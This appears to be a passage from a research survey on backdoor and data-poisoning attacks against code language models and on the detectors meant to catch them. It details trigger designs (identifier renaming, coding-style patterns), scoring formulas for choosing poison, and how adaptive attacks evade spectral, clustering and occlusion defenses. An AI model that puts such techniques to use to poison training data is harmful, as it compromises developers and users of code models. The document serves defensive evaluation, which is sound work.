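Each change strengthened the attack by two to four points. AFRAIDOOR averages 79.8% in the same settings, so most of STAB's lead disappears without the flat surrogate. The paper concludes that choosing names one by one makes the triggers easier to detect, because that version has a lower ASR-D. However, filtering lowered its success rate slightly less than it lowered the full attack's, so its ASR-D is lower only because it was weaker before filtering.

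### Renaming can mislead a model nobody poisoned

Like the AFRAIDOOR paper, the STAB paper gives no success rate on an unpoisoned model. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues showed why this control matters. Using models trained on clean data, they searched for one identifier that would push a model toward a chosen output on many programs. Their success rate counts only programs for which the model did not already give that output, so ordinary errors don't inflate it.

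| Task | CodeBERT (%) | CodeT5 (%) | UniXcoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling defective code as sound | 57.2 | 9.9 | 73.8 |
| Labeling sound code as defective | 18.1 | 2.8 | 62.3 |
| Replacing a word in a summary with its opposite | 1.3–9.9 | 7.1–22.4 | 1.0–5.2 |
| Replacing a symbol in a repair with its opposite | 2.2–9.1 | 1.2–6.0 | 1.2–3.9 |

Larger models had the same weakness. On summarization, the rates were 2.6% to 10.4% for StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder models with about a billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5 and searched it for triggers. One of the three triggers they transferred to GPT-3.5 worked on 12% of inputs.

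They trace these natural backdoors mainly to associations in the training data. In the code-search data, for example, `filename` occurs unusually often with queries about files. Changing the training settings made little difference, and the success rate on defect detection stayed around 40%.

Some of these triggers are only loosely "natural". An optimizer produced them, and one, `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, contains a piece that never occurs in the dataset. Chen and colleagues argue that natural triggers differ from universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a model on many inputs, because natural triggers exploit associations in the training data. But an optimizer looking for universal perturbations could exploit the same associations, so the two are hard to separate. The distinction doesn't matter to an experimenter who only wants to know what the poison added.

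They also found that natural triggers transferred best between models fine-tuned on the same dataset, which is the situation AFRAIDOOR assumed. Part of AFRAIDOOR's fall from 76% to 63–66% on Py150 could therefore come from losing associations that the surrogate and the victim had both learned from clean code, rather than from a weaker backdoor. STAB may need the control even more, because it searches for names that work on models other than the surrogate.

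The control could give higher rates for AFRAIDOOR or STAB than those in the table, because each trigger in the table had to work on many programs at once, while these two attacks choose names for each program separately.

Chen and colleagues also measured how far triggers shift a program's representation in CodeBERT. A fixed trigger in a poisoned model shifted it by about 0.3 in the first layer, 6.7 in the eighth and 7.8 in the last. The shift from a natural trigger in a clean model started at 1.0 and reached only 2.8. This is direct evidence that training on poisoned data amplifies the trigger, as Tran and colleagues expected for images. An attack that relied partly on existing associations might need less amplification and so be harder for a spectral defense to detect. Repeating the measurement on AFRAIDOOR's poisoned models would test this.

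Most defenses lowered the natural success rates only in some settings. The exception was unlearning, which retrains the model to ignore a trigger that the defender has recovered. It cut the success rate on defect detection from 37.7% to 1.9% for CodeBERT and from 68.1% to 1.2% for UniXcoder. But the recovery step searches for one trigger that works on many programs, and an attack that renames identifiers differently in each program may not have such a trigger.

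### Coding style as a trigger

In December 2025, Ye and colleagues looked for triggers that would survive the renaming of every identifier to a standard form and would not add dead code either. They rewrite part of the program in an equivalent but unusual style. This C loop, written for illustration, adds up an array:

```c
int sum = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    sum += a[i];
}
```

With the condition moved inside the loop, it computes the same sum:

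```c
int sum = 0;
int i = 0;
for (;;) {
    if (i >= n) break;
    sum += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

Every line in the second version is necessary, so static analysis has nothing to delete. The trigger's text varies because it comes from each program's own code, but the rewriting rule is always the same. Structural triggers are therefore less varied than AFRAIDOOR's names, even if no two poisoned programs share a line.

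Ye and colleagues cataloged 25 such patterns in nine groups, including loop forms, ways of incrementing a variable, places to declare variables and naming conventions. They looked for patterns that occur in fewer than 10% of programs in The Stack, a large collection of public code. Common patterns make poor triggers, as Sun and colleagues found with the token `get`. When a trigger appeared in 60% of the clean programs, the average attack success rate fell below 50%.

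They then ranked the rare patterns by how fast a model learns them:

TS = (L₁ − L_k) / L₁

Here L₁ is the average loss on the poisoned examples after one epoch and L_k the loss after k epochs, with k around 2 or 3. Across 15 triggers at 1% poisoning, this score had a correlation with the attack success rate of 0.84 on clone detection and 0.79 on defect detection. However, one pattern scored 0.72 on clone detection even though its attack never succeeded.

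The strongest pattern on defect detection was starting identifiers with an underscore, which changes names rather than code structure. It succeeded 97.3% of the time at 1% poisoning, compared with 84.6% for dynamic memory allocation and 77.4% for the loop above. Renaming identifiers to standard names would remove the underscores as easily as it removes AFRAIDOOR's triggers, so the attacks that would survive this defense are weaker than the best published ones.

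The next table compares AFRAIDOOR with the chosen style triggers on CodeBERT.

| Task | AFRAIDOOR, 1% poison | Style, 1% poison | AFRAIDOOR, 10% poison | Style, 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 88.4 | 70.5 | 100 | 95.5 |
| Clone detection | 99.7 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Code translation | 97.1 | 78.3 | 99.5 | 97.2 |
| Code repair | 88.2 | 97.7 | 88.1 | 98.7 |

Style triggers needed more poison on three of the four tasks. Ye and colleagues label their trigger lists for clone detection and code repair as C++ and Python, although both datasets are in Java, so the attacker may have used prevalence figures for the wrong language.

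### Detecting style triggers

Ye and colleagues ran four detectors at 10% poisoning: activation clustering, the spectral defense, BadActs, and DAN. BadActs looks for activations outside the range that clean inputs produce, and DAN measures a program's distance from clean examples in the model's intermediate layers. Each cell shows the percentage of poisoned programs flagged, then the percentage of clean programs flagged.

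| Detector | CodeT5, AFRAIDOOR | CodeT5, style | StarCoder, AFRAIDOOR | StarCoder, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 44.7 / 0 | 16.1 / 23.2 | 99.3 / 0 | 48.4 / 26.5 |
| Spectral | 81.7 / 2.0 | 19.5 / 4.1 | 43.6 / 5.7 | 30.3 / 3.3 |
| BadActs | 67.0 / 3.1 | 16.9 / 3.9 | 45.4 / 5.5 | 2.4 / 4.7 |
| DAN | 71.8 / 2.6 | 21.1 / 3.7 | 45.4 / 5.5 | 3.5 / 4.6 |

The spectral defense found 82% of AFRAIDOOR's poison on CodeT5 here, whereas it found 1% to 37% on average in Yang and colleagues' tests with CodeBERT. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the tasks differ and the higher poisoning rate should make the poison easier to find. But they add to the evidence from Le and colleagues that AFRAIDOOR's ability to evade this defense depended on the setup.

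Style triggers were harder to find, and in three of the eight cases the detector flagged a larger share of clean programs than of poisoned ones. Fixed dead code serves as a control. DAN found 73% of it on CodeT5 and 62% on StarCoder, so its low recall on style triggers is evidence that those triggers are stealthy. The spectral defense found only 23% of the dead code on StarCoder, a smaller share than it found of the style triggers, so its result on that model reflects a weak detector more than a stealthy attack.

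People in Ye and colleagues' reader study also found style triggers harder to spot than AFRAIDOOR's. By majority vote, the two groups of readers found 58% and 75% of the samples poisoned with AFRAIDOOR, but 42% and 50% of those poisoned with style triggers. Each group flagged 26% to 28% of the samples, so random flagging would have found about 27% of the poisoned ones, and the AFRAIDOOR rates were well above chance. Ye and colleagues call the samples balanced, but they also state that a quarter of each set of 50 was poisoned, and the published rates fit 12 poisoned samples out of 50.

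### Imposing one style

One possible defense is to rewrite all training code in one style. Ye and colleagues tested this against the loop trigger above, which succeeded 89.1% of the time at 5% poisoning. Converting the loops to a different `for` form cut success to 7.2%, but rewriting every program in the trigger's own form raised it to 99.2%. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

Converting `for` loops to `while` loops left success at 89.0%, which is surprising because the trigger is a `for` loop. Perhaps the conversion skipped loops without a condition. It may also have kept the `if (i >= n) break;` line, which would still have distinguished poisoned programs from clean ones.

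These results suggest that defenders should rewrite each group of patterns into its most common form. Attackers want rare patterns, so this should remove the trigger even if the defender doesn't know which pattern it is. This approach fails if the attacker uses a kind of variation that the defender hasn't listed. Ye and colleagues mention several, such as Python's rarely used `for`-`else` construct and recursion in place of simple loops.

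The ten language models each removed at least 92% of AFRAIDOOR's triggers by rewriting the code, but only 48% to 77% of the style triggers. Model size didn't predict performance. The paper calls the model that removed 48% the most effective defense, but it was the least effective. The rewritten programs also keep the attacker's labels, so the developer could still train on thousands of wrong answers.

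### Very little poison

If a rewriting model removes 97% of the triggers from a dataset with 10% poison, about 0.3% of the programs still carry one. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested whether an attacker can plant a backdoor with that little. Their idea is to choose carefully which programs to poison. They insert the trigger into a candidate program, make a second copy with the trigger masked or replaced by something harmless, and compute

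score = | log p(target | triggered) − log p(target | neutralized) |

A high score means that the trigger, rather than some other feature of the program, moves the model toward the target. The attacker discards the lowest-scoring candidates, draws new ones and repeats. On defect detection, the whole search took about 56 minutes.

The table shows success rates, in percent, for random and selected poison with the fixed and grammar triggers.

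| Task and poisoning rate | Poisoned programs | Fixed, random | Fixed, selected | Grammar, random | Grammar, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, 0.1% | 21 | 60.6 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.9 |
| Defect detection, 0.3% | 65 | 89.6 | 93.5 | 84.2 | 92.3 |
| Code repair, 0.2% | 93 | 57.8 | 84.8 | 48.3 | 61.3 |
| Code repair, 0.3% | 140 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 88.6 | 90.4 |

On defect detection, unpoisoned models already gave the target about 56% of the time. Poisoning 21 selected programs with the grammar trigger was enough to raise that rate by 18 percentage points. Results on code repair don't need to be corrected for a baseline rate like this.

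On code repair, the grammar trigger needed more poison than the fixed one, which fits Le and colleagues' argument that varied triggers are harder to plant. The difference is uncertain at 0.2% poison, where results for the same setting varied by 20 to 30 points between runs, except with the selected fixed trigger. These experiments used one fixed function name as the renaming trigger, so they don't show how little poison AFRAIDOOR or STAB would need.

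Lee and colleagues argue that less poison leaves detectors less to find, but they don't test a detector in any of their four research questions. The variance formula from the 2020 section supports this argument, since the shift poisoned representations need to supply the top singular direction rises to about 18 clean standard deviations at 0.3% poisoning and 32 at 0.1%. But selection could work against the attacker, because it favors programs in which the trigger changes the model's output most, and whose representations may also move furthest. Running the spectral defense on random and selected poison at the same rate would show which effect is larger.

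An attacker can also avoid poisoning the training data. *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) attacks current reasoning models by tampering with the user's prompt, so there is no poisoning rate and no dataset to filter. Of the five kinds of code trigger it compares, comments worked best and the "adaptive" kind worst. On one multiple-choice coding task, the other four kinds, including grammar triggers, succeeded every time against Qwen 3.6. The attacked model writes the adaptive trigger on request, whereas AFRAIDOOR chooses names by gradient search, so the adaptive trigger's poor results are weak evidence about AFRAIDOOR.

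## Which defense papers tested an attacker who knew the defense

AFRAIDOOR, STAB and the style triggers all got past some detectors, but nobody had tuned them against a specific detector. An attacker who has read the paper describing the detector is harder to defend against. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defenses published at nine conferences, about 58% of the proposed defenses consider such an attacker. The share is around 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences.

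### What counts as an adaptive test

The standard of testing a defense with an adaptive attack, one designed to beat that defense, comes from research on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defense paper in that field included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They could still break all thirteen of the defenses they picked. They put part of the blame on researchers reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. By the same reasoning, running AFRAIDOOR unchanged against a new detector wouldn't be an adaptive test, even if Yang and colleagues had designed it to beat the spectral defense.

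Several requirements emerge from their thirteen case studies:

- The attacker gets all the knowledge that the paper's own threat model allows. For these defenses, that included the model's architecture and weights.
- The attack targets the whole defense, or the component on which the rest depends.
- The quantity being optimized has to track success. In several of the original evaluations, even a perfect optimizer could have reached the best value of the chosen loss without fooling the model.
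- The evaluator tries more than one way of optimizing, and starts with the simplest.

No single strategy worked against all thirteen defenses, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They also stress that breaking a defense doesn't show its idea is worthless.

This standard needs one adjustment for poisoning. An attacker who crafts an adversarial example can test it on the finished model and revise it repeatedly, but a poisoner has to release the code before the victim's model exists and may never learn which examples a filter removed. The nearest equivalent of full knowledge is an attacker who knows the detector's algorithm and settings and can run a copy on a surrogate model, but lacks the victim's weights and the rest of the training data.

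### The precedents in computer vision

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, pointed out that earlier defenses implicitly assumed an attacker who didn't know the detection algorithm. Their attacker knows the algorithm and controls both the training data and the training process. The attacker trains a second network to distinguish triggered images from clean ones using the model's representations, while training the model both to classify well and to make the second network fail. This adds a detection penalty to the model's training objective, which AFRAIDOOR's objective lacks.

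The attackers put a small white square on 5% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, spectral filtering reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 1.5%, and activation clustering reduced it to 1.9%. The new backdoor still succeeded 97.3% of the time after spectral filtering and 96.2% after activation clustering. A third defense, which prunes suspicious neurons, could remove the new backdoor only by lowering the model's accuracy to about 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. These results should worry anyone who downloads a trained model from a stranger, but they matter less to a developer who collects the data and trains the model in-house.

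In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022; not the Qi who designed ONION), the attacker controlled only the data. The attack targeted the assumption behind spectral signatures, clustering and two newer detectors, that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's representations. The attacker left the correct labels on some triggered images, which discouraged the model from treating the trigger as a shortcut, and used weaker and more varied triggers in the training data than in the final attack.

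Qi and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 includes two earlier attacks, ISSBA and Dynamic, that give each image its own trigger. This separates two meanings of "adaptive" that the literature on code tends to blur, a trigger that varies with the input and an attack designed to evade defenses. SPECTRE, the strongest of the four detectors, found 100% of ISSBA's mislabeled images and 99.8% of Dynamic's, but 6.9% and 0% of those from the two attacks that Qi and colleagues designed. After filtering and retraining, ISSBA and Dynamic succeeded 1.0% and 7.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% and 94.8% for Qi and colleagues' attacks.

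A weaker detector would have hidden much of this difference. Activation clustering found none of the mislabeled images from ISSBA or from either adaptive attack, so with that detector alone, ISSBA would have seemed just as stealthy as an attack designed to defeat it. The evidence for AFRAIDOOR's stealth has the same weakness, because the experiments that tested it used clustering and several versions of the spectral test, but not SPECTRE.

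Varying the trigger alone didn't help the attacker much either. When Qi and colleagues kept the weakened, varied triggers but dropped the correctly labeled images, SPECTRE found 67.3% of the poisoned images, and the attack succeeded only 9.1% of the time after retraining.

The adaptive attacks used 150 mislabeled images and became much less stealthy as that number approached 1,000. Someone who knew which images were poisoned could still partly separate them from the clean ones, so a better detector might too. These results on small photographs may not carry over to programs, where an attacker can't simply make a trigger fainter.

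According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), every backdoor defense has to assume something about the data or the attack, because the task is otherwise ill-defined. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it, whether the defense is for images or code.

### Three strengths of test

Tests of code defenses fall into three groups:

- **Established triggers.** The defender runs the detector on attacks that were already in the literature, such as fixed dead code.
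- **Stealthy triggers.** The attacker tried to be hard to detect in general, but didn't build the attack around the defense under test.
- **Adaptive attacker.** Someone designed or optimized the attack with this defense in mind, and then measured whether it worked.

AFRAIDOOR and STAB both belong with the stealthy triggers, although STAB is a closer call. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, which introduces STAB, names two defenses, KillBadCode and EliBadCode, and its stated goal is a backdoor that still works when a developer deploys such defenses. STAB's designers therefore knew about both, but they did not use that knowledge in the search for identifier names.

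The style triggers are another borderline case. Ye and colleagues designed them with one remedy in mind, renaming every identifier, and expected developers and automated defenses to flag rare patterns less often. But they chose the triggers without using the four detectors they ran.

When Lee and colleagues and Mu and colleagues call AFRAIDOOR's triggers "adaptive", they mean only that the triggers vary from program to program.

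The table covers five papers that propose or improve a detector for code. Grammar triggers vary at random, so they don't count as fitted to the program.

| Paper and defense | Triggers tested | Trigger fitted to each program? | Attacker knew the defense? | Attack optimized against it? | What the authors claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, spectral test | Fixed and grammar dead code | No | No | No | Finds almost all poison, across languages and models |
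| Hussain and colleagues, OSeqL | Single lines of dead code | No | No | No | Almost 100% recall, but subtler triggers may defeat it |
| Mu and colleagues, CodePurify | Three kinds of dead code, one fixed renaming | No | No | No | Robust across attacks and poisoning rates |
| Sun and colleagues, KillBadCode | Fixed and grammar dead code, attached tokens, one fixed renaming | No | Only in an argument about common tokens | No | 100% recall, with 8.30% of clean programs flagged |
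| Le and colleagues, spectral test with tuned settings | Fixed and grammar dead code, AFRAIDOOR-style renaming | Yes | No | No | Better settings lower attack success by 41.67% on average |

Four of the five papers used only established triggers, while Le and colleagues also tested a stealthy one. None of the triggers in the table was tuned to the detector it faced, so all five claims are about attackers who hadn't prepared for the defense. The defenses might still work against attackers who had.

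Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi considered an informed attacker, but only one trying to get dead code past a compiler. They didn't consider one trying to evade their own spectral test, although Tan and Shokri had defeated the original version of that test a year earlier.

The omission is more serious for OSeqL because of its threat model. Hussain and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons the data, trains the model and publishes it in a public repository for developers to use. Tan and Shokri's attacker had the same kind of control. Such an attacker could directly shape how the model responds to missing lines, instead of relying on the training data to produce the right behavior.

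Mu and colleagues assume that the defender knows backdoors exist but has no information about the trigger. They don't specify what the attacker knows about the defender. They recommend CodePurify when the type of attack is unknown because it handles both dead code and renaming, which they call the dominant forms of attack in the literature. This advice is reasonable against an attacker who uses published attacks, but weaker against one who has read the CodePurify paper and knows that the method looks for a single element with an unusually large effect.

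Sun and colleagues come closest to testing an attacker who knew the defense. They argue that switching to a natural token such as `get` would weaken the backdoor, which is relevant but covers only one way an attacker could respond to KillBadCode.

Le and colleagues tuned the detector to each attack and left the attacks unchanged, which is roughly the reverse of an adaptive test.

### Four defenses that rely on other assumptions

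For four more defenses, the most useful evidence comes from tests by other researchers. These tests can't show whether the designers of each defense tried an adaptive attacker themselves, but they help identify the assumptions such an attacker would target.

*Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022) introduced both an attack, CodePoisoner, and a data filter, CodeDetector. The filter is meant to find every poisoned sample without losing clean ones, and the paper tests it against five attack approaches. CodeDetector trains a model on the suspect data and uses the model's gradients to list the tokens that most influence its output. It then adds each of these tokens to clean programs. If the model's performance falls by more than a threshold (0.3 in the paper), CodeDetector discards every program that contains the token.

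This works for a one-token trigger, but Sun and colleagues found that it fails when a trigger has several tokens. They trained a clone detector on data poisoned with a grammar trigger, then added the trigger's tokens to clean programs one at a time. The most damaging token, `sin`, lowered the F1 score by only 0.01, while the complete trigger lowered it to about zero. The 2020 attack therefore defeated the 2022 defense without any adaptation.

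OSeqL and CodePurify use occlusion to look for a part whose removal turns the backdoor off, while CodeDetector looks for a part that turns it on by itself. A trigger whose effect comes from many parts together can evade both tests, so running both might add less protection than it seems.

EliBadCode, from the 2024 paper *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, tries to reconstruct the trigger from an already trained model and then trains the model to ignore it. This requires many programs to share a trigger, which may not be the case with AFRAIDOOR.

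*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) describes DeCE as a method based on a "deceptive cross-entropy loss", which replaces the usual loss during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tried it on natural backdoors. In a code-search model based on CodeBERT, the triggered code ranked on average in the top 27.2% of results without a defense and in the top 35.7% with DeCE. A trigger with no effect would give 50%.

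The data filters activation clustering and KillBadCode also moved the average rank, to 34.3% and 33.6%, even though the training data contained no poison for them to remove. Most of the improvement with DeCE could therefore come from retraining the model under slightly different conditions. Because the model wasn't poisoned, the experiment also doesn't test DeCE against any poisoner, adaptive or not.

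*Semantic Consensus Decoding* introduces a defense of the same name that acts while a model generates Verilog, a hardware description language. Hardware vulnerabilities are hard to patch, so it makes sense to add a safeguard at the last step before the code appears. An adaptive test would have to measure the output with the modified decoding switched on, since an attack that succeeds under ordinary decoding might fail under the defense, or vice versa.

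### What defenders can say in reply

Defenders have three reasonable objections to the adaptive standard, and researchers have measured some of what they rest on.

Many real poisoners don't know which defense the victim uses. This handicaps them more than it would someone attacking a deployed model, because a poisoner gets little feedback. But none of the experiments on code compares attackers who know the detector with attackers who don't. Secrecy is also weak protection for a published defense. Sun and colleagues have released KillBadCode's code, for example, so an attacker can run it, though STAB largely evaded KillBadCode without running it.

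Another objection is that the poison has to survive data collection. Renaming triggers are designed to compile and preserve behavior, so automated filters are more likely to catch careless dead code than AFRAIDOOR, although rewriting the code with a language model removes most of its triggers too. The main experiments on AFRAIDOOR and STAB insert the poison directly into a finished training set. They don't test whether poison published in a public repository would survive duplicate removal, parsing and sampling, so they can't show how much an attacker would have to publish to reach a poisoning rate of 5%, or even 1%.

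Defenders can also point out that stealthier attacks succeed less often. In image experiments by Qi and colleagues, one attack succeeded 89.0% of the time with 150 mislabeled images and no correctly labeled ones. Adding 150 correctly labeled images reduced this to 76.5%, and adding 450 reduced it to 56.5%. After filtering with SPECTRE, though, the stealthier version succeeded 69.0% of the time, compared with 9.1% for the less stealthy one.

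Whether the price is worth paying depends on how likely the defense is. If p is the probability that the victim uses SPECTRE, the attacker's expected success rates in percent are

without the extra images: 89.0 − 79.9p

with 150 extra images: 76.5 − 7.5p

The two versions do equally well at p ≈ 0.17, so an attacker who sees more than about a one-in-six chance of meeting this detector does better with the stealthy version, ignoring the extra work of planting twice as many images. Uncertainty about the defense therefore doesn't protect the victim much unless the attacker is fairly sure there is no defense.

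The same calculation for code gives opposite answers depending on which experiments it uses. With Yang and colleagues' figures for summarization, AFRAIDOOR is a better choice than the fixed trigger if the chance of facing the spectral defense is above 5%. With Le and colleagues' figures for the standard setting at the same poisoning rate, AFRAIDOOR's stealth never makes it the better choice.

Both calculations concern stealth that the attacker achieved without trying to evade a detector. None of the papers in the table measures how much harder the attack would be if the attacker did try. It could be much harder, because a name that passes a detector may push the model only weakly toward the target, and an attacker who has to pass a spectral test, a naturalness test and an occlusion test at once has fewer names to choose from. But the difference could also be small, since large programs offer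 many variables and many acceptable names for each.

### What an adaptive test would require

The requirements differ with the assumption that each kind of defense makes.

- **Spectral and clustering defenses** assume that the poison shifts the model's representations. A test needs an attacker who takes the size of that shift into account, and it should use the strongest available detector of this kind as well as the original. The evaluator also has to check that a low score on the attacker's surrogate still means a low score on the victim's model. Otherwise a failed attack may only show that the surrogate was a poor guide.
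- **Naturalness defenses** assume that trigger tokens are surprising and, in KillBadCode's case, that they recur. The attacker should know what kind of language model the defender uses, and the results should cover both halves of the assumption separately.
- **Occlusion defenses** assume that one removable part carries most of the effect. The test needs an attacker who knows how large the removed parts are. The defender should then be allowed to remove larger parts, with the loss of clean performance reported alongside.
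- **Trigger recovery** assumes a trigger that works on many programs. The test needs attacks for which no such trigger exists, plus a check that the backdoor is still strong enough to matter.
- **Changes to training or decoding** alter the system under attack. The attacker's surrogate should include the change, as Tramèr and colleagues recommend for any component of a defense.

In each case, the evaluator has to state in advance what the attacker knows. Comparing the attack's success rates with and without the defense then shows how much success the attacker loses by staying hidden. None of the five papers in the table reports this loss for an attacker who was targeting the paper's own detector. A developer who plans to combine several defenses needs the test run on the combination, since an attack that evades each one separately may not evade them all together.
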